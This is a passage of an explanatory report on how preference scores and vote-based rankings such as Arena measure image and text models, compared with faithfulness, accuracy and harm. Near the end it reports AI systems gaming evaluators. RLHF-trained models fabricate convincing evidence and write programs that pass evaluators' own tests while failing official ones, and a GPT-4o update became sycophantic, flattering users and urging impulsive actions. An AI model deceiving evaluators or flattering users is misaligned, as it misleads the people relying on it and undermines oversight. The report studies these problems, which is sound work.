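Here r is the image's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If r is simply the sum of a preference score and a checklist score, the one that varies more has more influence. Ban's team therefore used a variant called GDPO, which standardizes each reward separately and then adds the results:

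Aₖ = (rₖ − μₖ) / σₖ, and A = Σ wₖAₖ

where k stands for one of the rewards and wₖ is its weight. The table compares the methods for four hypothetical images, with both weights set to 1.

| Image | Preference score | Checklist | Advantage from plain sum | Advantage with separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 2.05 |
| B | 12 | 0.5 | 1.16 | −0.15 |
| C | 9 | 0.7 | −0.64 | −0.63 |
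| D | 8 | 0.7 | −1.29 | −1.26 |

Training on the plain sum encourages image B most, although that image fails half the checklist. Normalizing the scores separately makes training encourage image A strongly and discourage image B slightly.

The experiments support adding the checklist more clearly than they support separate normalization. On 1,000 prompts, the version with separate normalization won 51.3% of comparisons with the plain-sum version, a lead small enough to be due to chance. On faithfulness alone, the plain sum won 57.2%. The checklist may have varied more than PickScore in these runs, which would have given faithfulness more influence in the plain sum. The faithfulness results are rough because the researchers extracted them from the judge's written comments with a keyword search that left 30% to 40% of the judgments unclassified.

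A generator could also learn to exploit mistakes by the judge that rewards it. The judge during training was Qwen3.5-27B, so the results from Gemini 3 Flash are a useful check. They show that both generators gained about eight points on Arena-T2I Hard, which suggests that much of the improvement is real. But the same language model wrote the training and test questions, and nobody checked the trained generators' answers by hand.

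Ban's team collected 1,899 human votes on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Each voter saw two images for a prompt, in random order, and had to choose one. The version trained on PickScore and the checklist won 64.1% of votes overall.

| Opponent | Votes | Won by PickScore and checklist |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 223 | 95.5% |
| Four scores together | 242 | 70.2% |
| DreamSync | 211 | 64.9% |
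| HPSv3 | 189 | 63.0% |
| PickScore | 274 | 56.2% |
| No extra training | 760 | 55.9% |

DreamSync repeatedly trains a generator on its own best images. Its overall preference figure depends on how many votes each opponent received, so the results against each opponent are more informative. The lead over PickScore alone is barely larger than chance would easily explain. The lead over the original generator is firmer, although the researchers collected 496 of those votes later because the earlier ones had been close to even. The votes confirm that people like the result, but they measure overall preference, so they can't confirm the rise in faithfulness.

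*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* reports over-optimization with a newer generator, FLUX.2-dev. When the researchers trained it on PickScore alone, the score kept rising while image quality leveled off and then fell. The same happened when they trained it on their much larger set of Arena votes, so more votes don't appear to remove the problem.

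To their mix of preference and checklist rewards, the researchers therefore added vetoes. A vision-language judge looks for faults they had seen during training, such as garbled text or a photographic look in a requested cartoon. If it finds one, the standardized preference reward z becomes

z − max(z, 0)

so a reward of 1.2 becomes 0, while a reward of −0.4 stays the same. An image earns nothing extra for avoiding the fault, which gives the generator less reason to exploit the judge. The resulting model gained 69 points on Arena's leaderboard, from about 1133 to 1202, with margins of error of 14 and 13 points. Vetoes can only catch faults that someone has already noticed, however, and the Arena gain is another measure of preference.

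### Unsafe images after noise adjustment

MJ-Bench's results don't show whether PickScore favors exposed bodies, because the captions and the retouching of the safe images could also explain them. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (April 2026), Abdel Magid and colleagues avoided both problems. They used prompts that did not request nudity, such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike", and varied the person's gender, race and activity. Three fast generators each made an image for every prompt, and ReNO then adjusted the noise over 100 steps to raise one score.

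The researchers ran Freepik's image classifier on each image before and after the adjustment. It rates sexual or otherwise inappropriate content at four levels (neutral, low, medium and high), and they counted every level except neutral as unsafe. With PickScore, the share of unsafe images rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male subjects. PickScore had the largest effect of the scores they tested, and its largest increase for a single generator was 25 points, with PixArt-α.

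These figures don't directly measure violations of a content policy. An image that moves from neutral to low counts as much as one that moves from neutral to high, though many policies would allow the first. Light clothing is expected for some prompts, such as those about running on a beach, but that can't explain a rise when the prompt stays the same.

The classifier may flag women's bodies more readily than men's, which would exaggerate the difference between them. The researchers therefore also calculated the proportion of each visible person that was bare skin, not counting the face as bare skin. With PickScore, this proportion rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Bare skin isn't necessarily sexual, and no humans labeled the images, but because the two measures agree, classifier bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

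### Shifts in perceived race and gender

Raising a score can also change who appears in an image. Abdel Magid's team tested this by first searching for noise that made a generator draw, say, an Asian female doctor from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor. They did this for combinations of four racial groups, two genders and 15 occupations. They then used ReNO to raise a score with the same neutral prompt.

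After optimization with HPSv2, 89.2% of the images that had shown a non-White person showed someone classified as White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. More than 39% of the images that had shown a woman showed someone classified as a man after optimization with ImageReward, and more than 26% did with CLIP.

The drift toward White faces depends on what the score rewards. The researchers also lowered the scores, and when they did, images of Black, Latino and Asian people were more likely to keep their original classification. This partly addresses the possibility that the starting noise was unusual, so that any change might have returned the generator to the kind of doctor it most often produces.

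The team's tests on matched images, described earlier, are consistent with this. Each ReNO step moves toward a higher score, so even a small but consistent preference for White faces can add up over 100 steps. The tests also suggest that the effect should be weaker when images include uniforms and workplaces, because gender influenced scores less in those images than in images that showed only faces.

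The classifier for race and gender is another weak point. It compares each image's CLIP vector with the average vectors for groups of real people who reported their own race and gender. This measures resemblance to those groups, since a generated person has no identity to report. HPSv2 is also based on CLIP, so optimizing for it might change an image's CLIP vector in ways that people wouldn't see. The paper shows examples with obvious changes, but human labels on a random sample would give a better estimate of how common such changes are.

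### Smaller effects from ordinary fine-tuning

Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, measured a much smaller rise in unsafe images. They introduced Diffusion-KTO, a method that trains a generator directly on people's choices without using a preference model. They sorted the images in Pick-a-Pic into those that someone had preferred at least once and those that nobody had, then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to favor the first group. They compared the result with Diffusion-DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected images. A CLIP-based safety checker flagged the following shares of images:

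| Prompts | Before training | Diffusion-KTO | Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 4.4% | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| HPSv2 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The researchers call the rise marginal. It is small in absolute terms, but on Pick-a-Pic prompts it means 23% more flagged images with Diffusion-KTO and 32% more with Diffusion-DPO. If they used 2,500 images per version, as in their other tests on these prompts, the one-percentage-point rise could still be due to chance.

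The gap between one point and 19 points has several likely causes:

- ReNO raises PickScore directly for every image. Diffusion-KTO never maximizes a score, and its training penalizes large departures from the original generator.
- All of Abdel Magid's prompts asked for a full-body photo of a person. Pick-a-Pic and HPSv2 prompts also ask for landscapes, animals and objects, which are unlikely to become sexual.
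- Freepik's classifier has a "low" category, which counted as unsafe. Li's safety checker gave a single verdict and may have ignored mild cases.
- The two studies used different generators.

Nobody seems to have tested both methods with the same generator, prompts and classifier, so how much each cause contributes is unknown. Some evidence supports a role for prompts. *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) applied Diffusion-DPO's training method to the full Pick-a-Pic data and labeled images for three prompts about women, including "a woman standing". It reports that this training could lead to extremely harmful images, and that training on a filtered selection prevented this. An average over mixed prompts could easily hide such a result.

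Audits of the Pick-a-Pic data, including *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024), found pornography, sexualized depictions of women and girls, and child sexual abuse material. Filtering out such material is worthwhile regardless, but it may not be enough to prevent PickScore's effect, since voters can also favor revealing clothes in harmless images.

Diffusion-KTO also shows that training on votes does not always lead to over-optimization. In Li and colleagues' human study, people preferred its images to the original generator's 75% of the time, close to the 77.7% win rate measured with PickScore on prompts from the same collection. Li's team stopped after 10,000 small training steps, and stronger or longer training might have changed the result.

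### Comparing images before and after

An evaluator should find out whether anyone used a preference score to train the generator or select its images. If so, a rise in that score mainly shows that the optimization worked. A different preference score is a better check, but it may reflect the same tastes, so the evaluator still needs to measure faithfulness and the rate of unsafe images separately.

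An evaluation of fine-tuning should compare the original generator with several versions saved during training, using the same prompts and, where possible, the same initial noise. The last version may have the highest score without being the best. The judge of faithfulness should differ from any judge that supplied a training reward, and people should label a sample of outputs from each version.

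A natural test of best-of-n selection compares the winner with a randomly chosen image from the same batch. The evaluator should use the same n as the service, since a test with four images is weak evidence about a service that chooses from 64. For noise adjustment, the test compares images from before and after the adjustment, using the number of steps that users will get.

Safety tests need ordinary prompts as well as prompts about people of different genders and races, with separate results for each group. An evaluator would need about 7,300 independent images from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4.4% to 5.4% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise of 19 points would take around a hundred.

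## Read public rankings built from votes

Microsoft released the image generator MAI-Image-2.6 in August 2026. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) presents the ranking as "another step up in quality" and reports a gain of 79 points over the previous version. On the chess scale, that gain means visitors would choose the new version's image over the old one's about 61% of the time. The rating doesn't show whether they would choose it because it follows the prompt better, looks better overall, or has prettier faces. In Mannering's simulation, prettier faces were enough to move ratings.

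### How visitors' votes become a ranking

Anyone can vote on Arena. According to Arena's *How It Works*, visitors decide which of two unnamed models' answers "best fits your needs", and the site then reveals the names. Arena doesn't count votes from people who already knew which models they were comparing. Voters usually write the prompt themselves, so they know what they want, but nobody asks them to check the image against the prompt.

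Other arenas ask voters a different question. When Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched its image arena in 2024, it supplied the prompts and asked visitors which image best reflected them. That wording puts more weight on faithfulness, but the images' appearance probably still influenced the votes, as it did when Mannering's participants judged fidelity.

Arena's pool of votes has also changed. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the image rankings began to include votes from sessions with AI agents in October 2026. In May, Arena had started counting votes from ordinary chats, 10% of which it turns into battles between two random models. These votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had answered earlier in the chat. Arena corrected for both biases in four of its rankings, but not in the image ranking,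 and it is unclear whether that ranking includes such votes.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also allows a company to test several variants of an unreleased model under code names, see the results privately and withdraw any variant. A rating needs at least 1,000 votes. Judging by the margins of models with about 2,500 votes, the margin of error at 1,000 would be roughly 17 points. If a company tested five equally good variants, the luckiest would look about 10 points better than it was. Arena marks such a score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which should remove most of the luck. But the company can still release whichever variant voters liked most. This is best-of-n selection applied to whole generators, and it can favor attractive images over faithful ones in the same way.

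### Filters and refusals

Arena discards some votes before it calculates the ratings. In February 2026, it began using a language model to filter out prompts with no clear request for an image, about 15% of the total. Arena's examples of such prompts include a request for a one-page résumé, camera directions for a video, and the words "Random sfw". The ratings of strong generators then rose and those of weak ones fell, probably because votes on these prompts had been close to random.

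Arena also removes votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns, votes on prompts that try to make a model reveal its identity, and many of the repeats of very common prompts. These filters make the ranking a more reliable measure of preference, but none checks whether the winning image followed the prompt or was safe.

Arena's FAQ, changelog and leaderboard policy don't explain how a refusal counts in an image battle. Suppose a generator wins 60% of the battles in which it returns an image, but refuses 5% of prompts. If Arena drops the refused battles, the generator's rating will be about 70 points above its opponents' average. If Arena counts each refusal as a loss, the generator wins only 57% of its battles, and its lead shrinks to 49 points. The first rule would hide needless refusals, while the second would penalize a generator for refusing harmful requests. An evaluator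 therefore can't use the rating to judge how cautious a generator is.

### Category rankings

Arena has seven categories of image prompts: commercial design, 3D, cartoon and fantasy, photorealistic, art, portraits, and text rendering. Photorealistic prompts make up about 43% of the total and 3D prompts about 10%. A prompt can belong to several categories or to none.

Each category ranking uses the same kind of vote, restricted to certain prompts. A high rank in text rendering means that people liked a model's pictures when the prompt asked for lettering, whether or not anyone checked the spelling.

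The categories are still useful to someone choosing a model for a particular job. In January 2026, Qwen-Image-2512 was 13th overall but sixth for portraits. Google's Nano Banana 2.1 was eighth in Arena's 3D ranking of November 21, 2026, and 13th in its art ranking of November 29. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst took the top two places in both rankings. Their order differed, but the gaps of one and four points between them are too small to matter.

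There is no category for faithfulness or safety. Arena added an "Alignment Index" in October 2026, but it measures whether AI agents take unauthorized actions or falsely report finishing a task, not how well an image matches its prompt.

### Arena rank compared with faithfulness

Ban and colleagues, most of whom are affiliated with Arena, compared the ranks of 11 generators in Arena's overall ranking with their faithfulness scores on Arena-T2I Hard.

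| Generator | Arena place | Arena rating | Faithfulness | Faithfulness place among the 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 3 | 1244 | 0.855 | 1 |
| Grok Imagine | 8 | 1170 | 0.849 | 2 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 4 | 1242 | 0.796 | 3 |
| Recraft V4 | 29 | 1109 | 0.787 | 4 |
| Wan 2.6 | 21 | 1132 | 0.768 | 5 (tie) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 14 | 1152 | 0.768 | 5 (tie) |
| GPT-Image-1 | 27 | 1115 | 0.722 | 7 |
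| Imagen 4 Ultra | 17 | 1148 | 0.680 | 8 |
| Imagen 4 | 22 | 1130 | 0.659 | 9 |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 15 | 1151 | 0.609 | 10 |
| Ideogram 3.0 | 42 | 1049 | 0.523 | 11 |

The paper's abstract says that high arena rankings "fail to predict faithfulness", while a later passage calls rank a weak proxy. The milder wording fits the table better. The paper doesn't report a correlation, so the correlations and pair counts below are new calculations from its figures.

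The Spearman correlation between Arena rating and faithfulness is about 0.65, but with only 11 generators, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The correlation also depends heavily on a few generators, rising to 0.79 without Recraft V4 and falling to 0.36 without the generators at the top and bottom of the table.

Counting pairs may be more useful to someone choosing between two generators. The higher-rated generator was also the more faithful one in 40 of the 54 pairs that differed in faithfulness. When the ratings were at least 50 points apart, the higher-rated generator was more faithful in 27 of 28 pairs. When the gap was smaller, it was more faithful in 13 of 26, the same as chance. Nearly all the large gaps involve Gemini 3 Pro Image, GPT-Image-1.5 or Ideogram 3.0, so the 50-point threshold is not a general rule.

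Places can also make a small difference in preference look large. Hunyuan Image 3.0 was 14 places above Recraft V4, but its lead of 42 points corresponds to winning only about 56% of votes. Hunyuan was slightly more popular but met only 61% of the requirements, while Recraft met 79%. Places also change when new models arrive. In the ranking that Arena published on June 5, 2026, the only entry from Tencent, Hunyuan's developer, still had a rating of 1151 but was in 22nd place.

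The long prompts in Arena-T2I Hard average 2,522 characters, compared with 617 in the team's random sample of 10,000 prompts from Arena's visitors. A generator could satisfy nearly every short prompt and still fail many of these long ones.

However, the unusual prompts probably don't explain the imperfect correlation. The team also tested the 11 generators on the easier prompts of DPG-Bench and DSG, where scores correlate with Arena rating at 0.67 and 0.62. Hunyuan again did badly, tying for ninth on one and coming last on the other. Recraft V4 came sixth and eighth, so its ranking above its Arena place depends more on long prompts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged all three tests and could have favored Google's own generators, but it placed both versions of Imagen 4 near the bottom of Arena-T2I Hard.

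Newer models show a similar mismatch. Two versions of GPT-Image-2.5 placed first and third in Arena's art ranking of November 29, 2026, and no version of Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image) was in the top 15. But on the difficult prompts of *GenOlympiad*, Nano Banana Pro scored well above GPT-Image-2.5. An art ranking and a test of counting and geometry measure very different things, but the reversal is still a reason not to assume that the most popular generator is the most faithful.

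### Why votes reveal little about rare unsafe images

Suppose a generator returns an unsafe image for one prompt in 1,000, and voters reject that image every time. If the generator would otherwise win half its battles, it now wins 49.95%, and its rating falls by about 0.35 points. That drop is far too small to notice in Arena's June ranking, where the margins of error ran from 3 to 11 points. One generator with 115,675 votes had a margin of 4 points. Reducing that margin to 0.35 would take about 15 million votes, nearly three times as many as Arena had collected for all 70 models combined.

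Even an unsafe rate of 1% would lower the rating by only about 3.5 points. The rating might not fall at all, because a visitor who asks for a forged payslip or a sexual picture of a real person may be pleased to get it, and the person harmed by the image doesn't vote. If both generators return something unsafe, one still wins, and the vote looks the same as a vote between two harmless images.

Some Arena visitors probably submit unsafe prompts, since Ban and colleagues filtered the raw submissions for them before building their benchmark. But an ordinary mix of requests contains too few unsafe ones to test each category of a content policy.

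### Separate rankings on fresh prompts

A ranking can measure faithfulness separately from appeal. *DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used automatic judges instead of voters to produce separate rankings of 12 open image generators for alignment with the prompt, perceptual quality (whether the image is technically sound) and aesthetics.

The system writes new prompts for every round. The researchers broke 14,845 long image descriptions into parts, such as subjects, settings, lighting and logical constraints. To test alignment, the system combines a subject, a constraint such as a count or a position, and one other element. A language model turns the combination into a prompt and a checklist. There are about a trillion possible combinations, so a developer can't prepare a generator for each one.

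Two generators then make images for the same 15 prompts. For alignment, a vision-language judge compares each pair of images twice, once in each order, using the checklist and instructions to ignore beauty. Two other models judge quality and aesthetics. A generator wins the batch only if it wins more than 58% of the comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. With no ties, that means at least nine of the 15.

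Each generator has an estimated strength μ and an uncertainty σ, and its published score is

s = μ − 3σ

In the alignment ranking, FLUX.2-klein-4B had a μ of 1369 and a σ of 56, so its score (μ − 3σ) was 1201. Subtracting the uncertainty keeps a generator from ranking high after a few lucky batches. The table shows the rankings after 250 rounds.

| Generator | Alignment | Perceptual quality | Aesthetics |
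|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| LongCat-Image | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| FLUX.2-klein-4B | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| FLUX.1-Krea-dev | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| CogView4-6B | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 11 | 6 | 6 |
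| SDXL | 12 | 5 | 2 |

These places give a Spearman correlation of −0.10 between alignment and aesthetics, so a generator's rank on one is almost no help in predicting its rank on the other. SDXL has the largest gap, placing second on aesthetics and last on alignment. If aesthetics and alignment were also nearly unrelated among the 11 generators in Ban's table, votes based on looks alone would be unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.65 with faithfulness. Arena's voters may therefore give some weight to how well images follow the prompt, though the two tables have no generators in common, and voters may judge appeal differently from DynT2I-Eval's automatic judge.

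The aesthetic ranking is the least certain of the three. People judged 150 comparisons for each ranking and gave exactly the same answer as the automatic judge 84.7% of the time for alignment, 81.3% for perceptual quality and 76.0% for aesthetics. Wang and colleagues also caution that the aesthetic results depend on the judge and its training data.

To see whether fresh prompts make tuning harder, the researchers tried 26 settings of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on one set of 500 prompts and scored the results with VQAScore. The best setting ranked 23rd, 21st and 22nd on three new sets. Chance may explain this as much as tuning does, since the best of 26 settings on any one set has usually been lucky. Either way, a small lead on a fixed set of prompts is poor evidence that a generator is better.

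Arena's prompts also change constantly, so DynT2I-Eval's main advantage is that readers can see which quality explains a generator's rank. But DynT2I-Eval uses the same judges in every round, so a developer could still train a generator to exploit their mistakes.

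## Compare preference with accuracy and harm in text models

Chatbot rankings use the same kind of votes as image rankings, and developers train language models on similar votes. For text, however, faithfulness has two counterparts, instruction following and factual accuracy. An answer follows instructions if it does what the request asked, such as keeping to a length, format and topic. It is accurate if its claims are true, whatever the request said. An answer can follow every instruction and still be wrong, whereas a picture of an imaginary castle isn't false.

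Harmlessness covers offensive text and help with crimes, much like image safety, but it also covers advice that injures someone who follows it. Recommending the wrong dose of a drug, for example, is both inaccurate and harmful, so accuracy and harmlessness overlap more in text than faithfulness and safety do in images.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, turned these qualities into yes/no questions for annotators. Their ten error types include harmful content, factual errors, wrong formatting, irrelevance and refusing a reasonable request. Another type is inconsistency, where the answer misrepresents information in the request. Text researchers often call the absence of this error faithfulness, a narrower sense than the one used for images.

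### Clinicians' votes on medical answers

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' votes with their ratings of accuracy and harm. On a platform called MOOVE, more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 choices between paired answers to medical questions, without knowing which models had written them. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness (avoiding dangerous recommendations) and accuracy (correct facts that agree with current guidelines).

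A rating of −1 (notable issues that could mislead) or −2 (a severe failure) counts as a failure, so a failure rate of 18% doesn't mean that 18% of the answers were dangerous. The table lists the models in order of their Bradley-Terry preference scores. The last column shows which models also had to interpret images of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

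| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | ECG images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | no |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | no |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | no |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | yes |
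| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | no |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | no |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | no |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | yes |

GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, was the most preferred and also had the highest harmlessness failure rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second in preference, with a failure rate 10.8 points lower. Their preference scores differ by only 0.09, which means that clinicians would choose GPT-OSS over Gemini about 52% of the time. A hospital that looked only at the votes would have little reason to favor either model.

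### Why the models are hard to compare

The models did not answer the same questions, because each specialty chose models that suited its work and only some models received images. The five models that had to interpret ECGs have the five highest accuracy failure rates, and 86.9% of all answers about ECGs failed on accuracy. The accuracy column therefore reflects which models had to read ECGs more than which model is most accurate. Elhassan and colleagues warn against using the table as a direct comparison.

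Some figures also come from very few ratings. Llama 3.3 has an average accuracy of 1.67, with a confidence interval from 1.01 to 2.32, which extends past the scale's maximum of 2. Three ratings of 2, 2 and 1 would produce exactly that interval, so the model's 0.0% failure rate is almost meaningless.

The paper's main figure reports a Spearman correlation of −0.64 and a Pearson correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures. It is unclear from the caption whether "preference" means the rank, where 1 is best, or the score, where higher is better. If it means the rank, clinicians preferred models that failed more often. The other reading would undercut the paper's argument, because clinicians would have preferred models that failed less often.

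The main table supports neither reading. Ranking the 12 models from most to least preferred, and from lowest to highest failure rate, gives

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 267.5) / (12 × 143) ≈ 0.06

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The Pearson correlation between preference score and failure rate is also close to zero, at −0.06.

This result is fragile too. Leaving out GPT-OSS raises the Spearman correlation to 0.38, and leaving out Llama 3.3 as well raises it to 0.64. That matches the size of the printed figure, but it may be a coincidence. The paper mentions 13 models and lists 12, but the missing model can't explain the discrepancy in the correlation, because no position for it would produce 0.64 or −0.64. With 12 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.6.

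The paper contains other contradictions. Its text says some of the most preferred models have negative average ratings for harmlessness and accuracy, but the only negative average in the table is the accuracy of Qwen-VL Max, which came ninth in preference. A separate table lists harmlessness failure rates of 22% for shorter cases and 37% for longer ones, although no model in the main table exceeds 18%. The two tables probably use different sets of ratings.

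The team also has a stake in the comparison because several of its members helped develop Meditron (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026, *Fully Open Meditron*), a version of which came tenth in preference. A paper that questions preference rankings could help a model that does badly in them. But the results were also unfavorable to Meditron on harmlessness, where its failure rate was more than twice that of plain Llama 3.3.

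### Votes and ratings from the same clinician

Comparing answers within a pair avoids differences between cases, because the same clinician rates both answers to the same question. About a fifth of the pairs (5,168) had complete data. The table, calculated from the rates in the paper, shows how clinicians rated the answer they chose relative to the one they rejected.

| Criterion | Chosen answer higher | Same rating | Chosen answer lower |
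|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Elhassan's team call the last column the contradiction rate. They put more weight on the last two columns combined, and conclude that 39% to 46% of votes carry no positive safety signal on a given criterion. Most of those votes are ties, however, and a clinician who finds two answers equally safe has to choose on some other basis. The clinician chose the safer answer 93% of the time when the harmlessness ratings differed, and the more accurate answer 97% of the time when the accuracy ratings differed. In 19.8% of pairs, the chosen answer had no advantage on any criterion.

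These figures make the votes look much better than the paper's title suggests, but the figures may be too favorable. A clinician who overlooks an error will miss it in both the vote and the rating. People also tend to rate an answer they dislike as worse in every respect. Hosking and colleagues tested for this by pairing a normal answer with one that the same model had written for a different request. Annotators rated the misplaced answer as less factual, although an off-topic claim can still be true.

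Agreement within pairs can also be high when the failure rate is high because, as in image rankings, one answer wins even when both are harmful.

### Surface features and the adjusted ranking

To find out what drove the votes, Elhassan's team tried to predict them from different groups of features. They measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that predicts no better than chance and approaches 1 for perfect prediction. Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness (the paper's "surface features") scored 0.588. Refusals and advice to seek care scored almost nothing. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores gives the shares the paper reports, 51.6% for surface features and 48.3% for safety (accuracy and harmlessness).

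Those shares overlap, since the fit with all the features together was 0.731, far less than the sum of the separate figures. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings improved the fit by 0.180, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features improved it by 0.143. The rest, more than half of the fit, could be attributed to either group, because accurate answers also tended to be clear and complete.

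Completeness also matters to safety in medicine, so it seems odd to call it a surface feature. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice, reports from 12,747 expert annotations that omissions account for more than 80% of severe errors. A clinician who prefers the more complete answer may therefore be making a sound judgment about safety. But winning answers were generally longer, and a long answer can look complete when it isn't.

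The paper also proposes an adjusted ranking. If a clinician preferred answer A but rated B higher on harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers counted the vote as one for B and refitted the Bradley-Terry model. They report that several models that were more cautious moved up and some that were persuasive but weaker moved down.

The adjustment is easy to apply, but judging by the contradiction rates, it would probably reverse at most about 6% of votes, so it should mainly reorder models that were already close. It doesn't change the vote when both answers are equally harmful, and it doesn't correct for the different cases. A minimum standard for harmlessness would catch a model that often fails, whereas this adjustment might still rank it first.

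The study is good evidence that a preference score doesn't show how often a model fails, but not that clinicians prefer harmful answers or that any of these models is safer than another.

### Earlier studies of human feedback

Hosking and colleagues had found signs of the same problem in 2023. One group of annotators marked errors in 900 outputs, such as summaries and product descriptions, and another group rated their overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller effects. Harmful content appeared in fewer than 1% of outputs, too few to show any effect.

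Annotators may have given factual errors little weight because they found them hard to spot. Agreement between annotators was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In a second experiment, the researchers instructed models to write in an assertive or a cautious tone, and checked 300 examples themselves for each error type. Annotators missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68), although good answers may sound more assertive.

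*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites studies showing that people and preference models favor answers that are longer or agree with the user. In *MedArena* (2026), a ranking based on clinicians' votes, clinicians cited depth and clarity more often than factual accuracy as reasons for their choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models favored jargon and vague statements more than people did. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

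In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when such judgments guide training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score well on an imitation of human judgment. In one task, the model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. In the other, it wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. The last two columns show how often they accepted wrong outputs.

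| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the share of correct outputs had barely changed, but the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their fabricated evidence was more convincing. Their faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's, but it passed all of the evaluator's own tests.

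*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later found serious problems in the original study's code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but training cut them to fewer than 500, so the model lacked the information to answer most questions. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could reward arguments for sounding right but could not check them against the text.

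Chandna's team repeated the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with full stories, a newer language model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the story text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. They didn't repeat the other two versions or the human evaluations.

Wen's study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. Its evidence about evaluators is stronger, because the evaluators did have the full story and still accepted far more wrong answers when the arguments were better. Chandna and her co-authors also acknowledge that training on feedback can reward models for misleading people, and note that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions.

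### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

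The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the positive user results, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

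OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment and gives no figures, so we don't know how much the thumbs-up reward contributed to the problem. It is clearer why the checks failed. OpenAI used users' approval both in training the model and in deciding whether to release it, so the release test shared a weakness with the training reward, as two preference scores for images can. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems such as sycophancy even when user tests look good.

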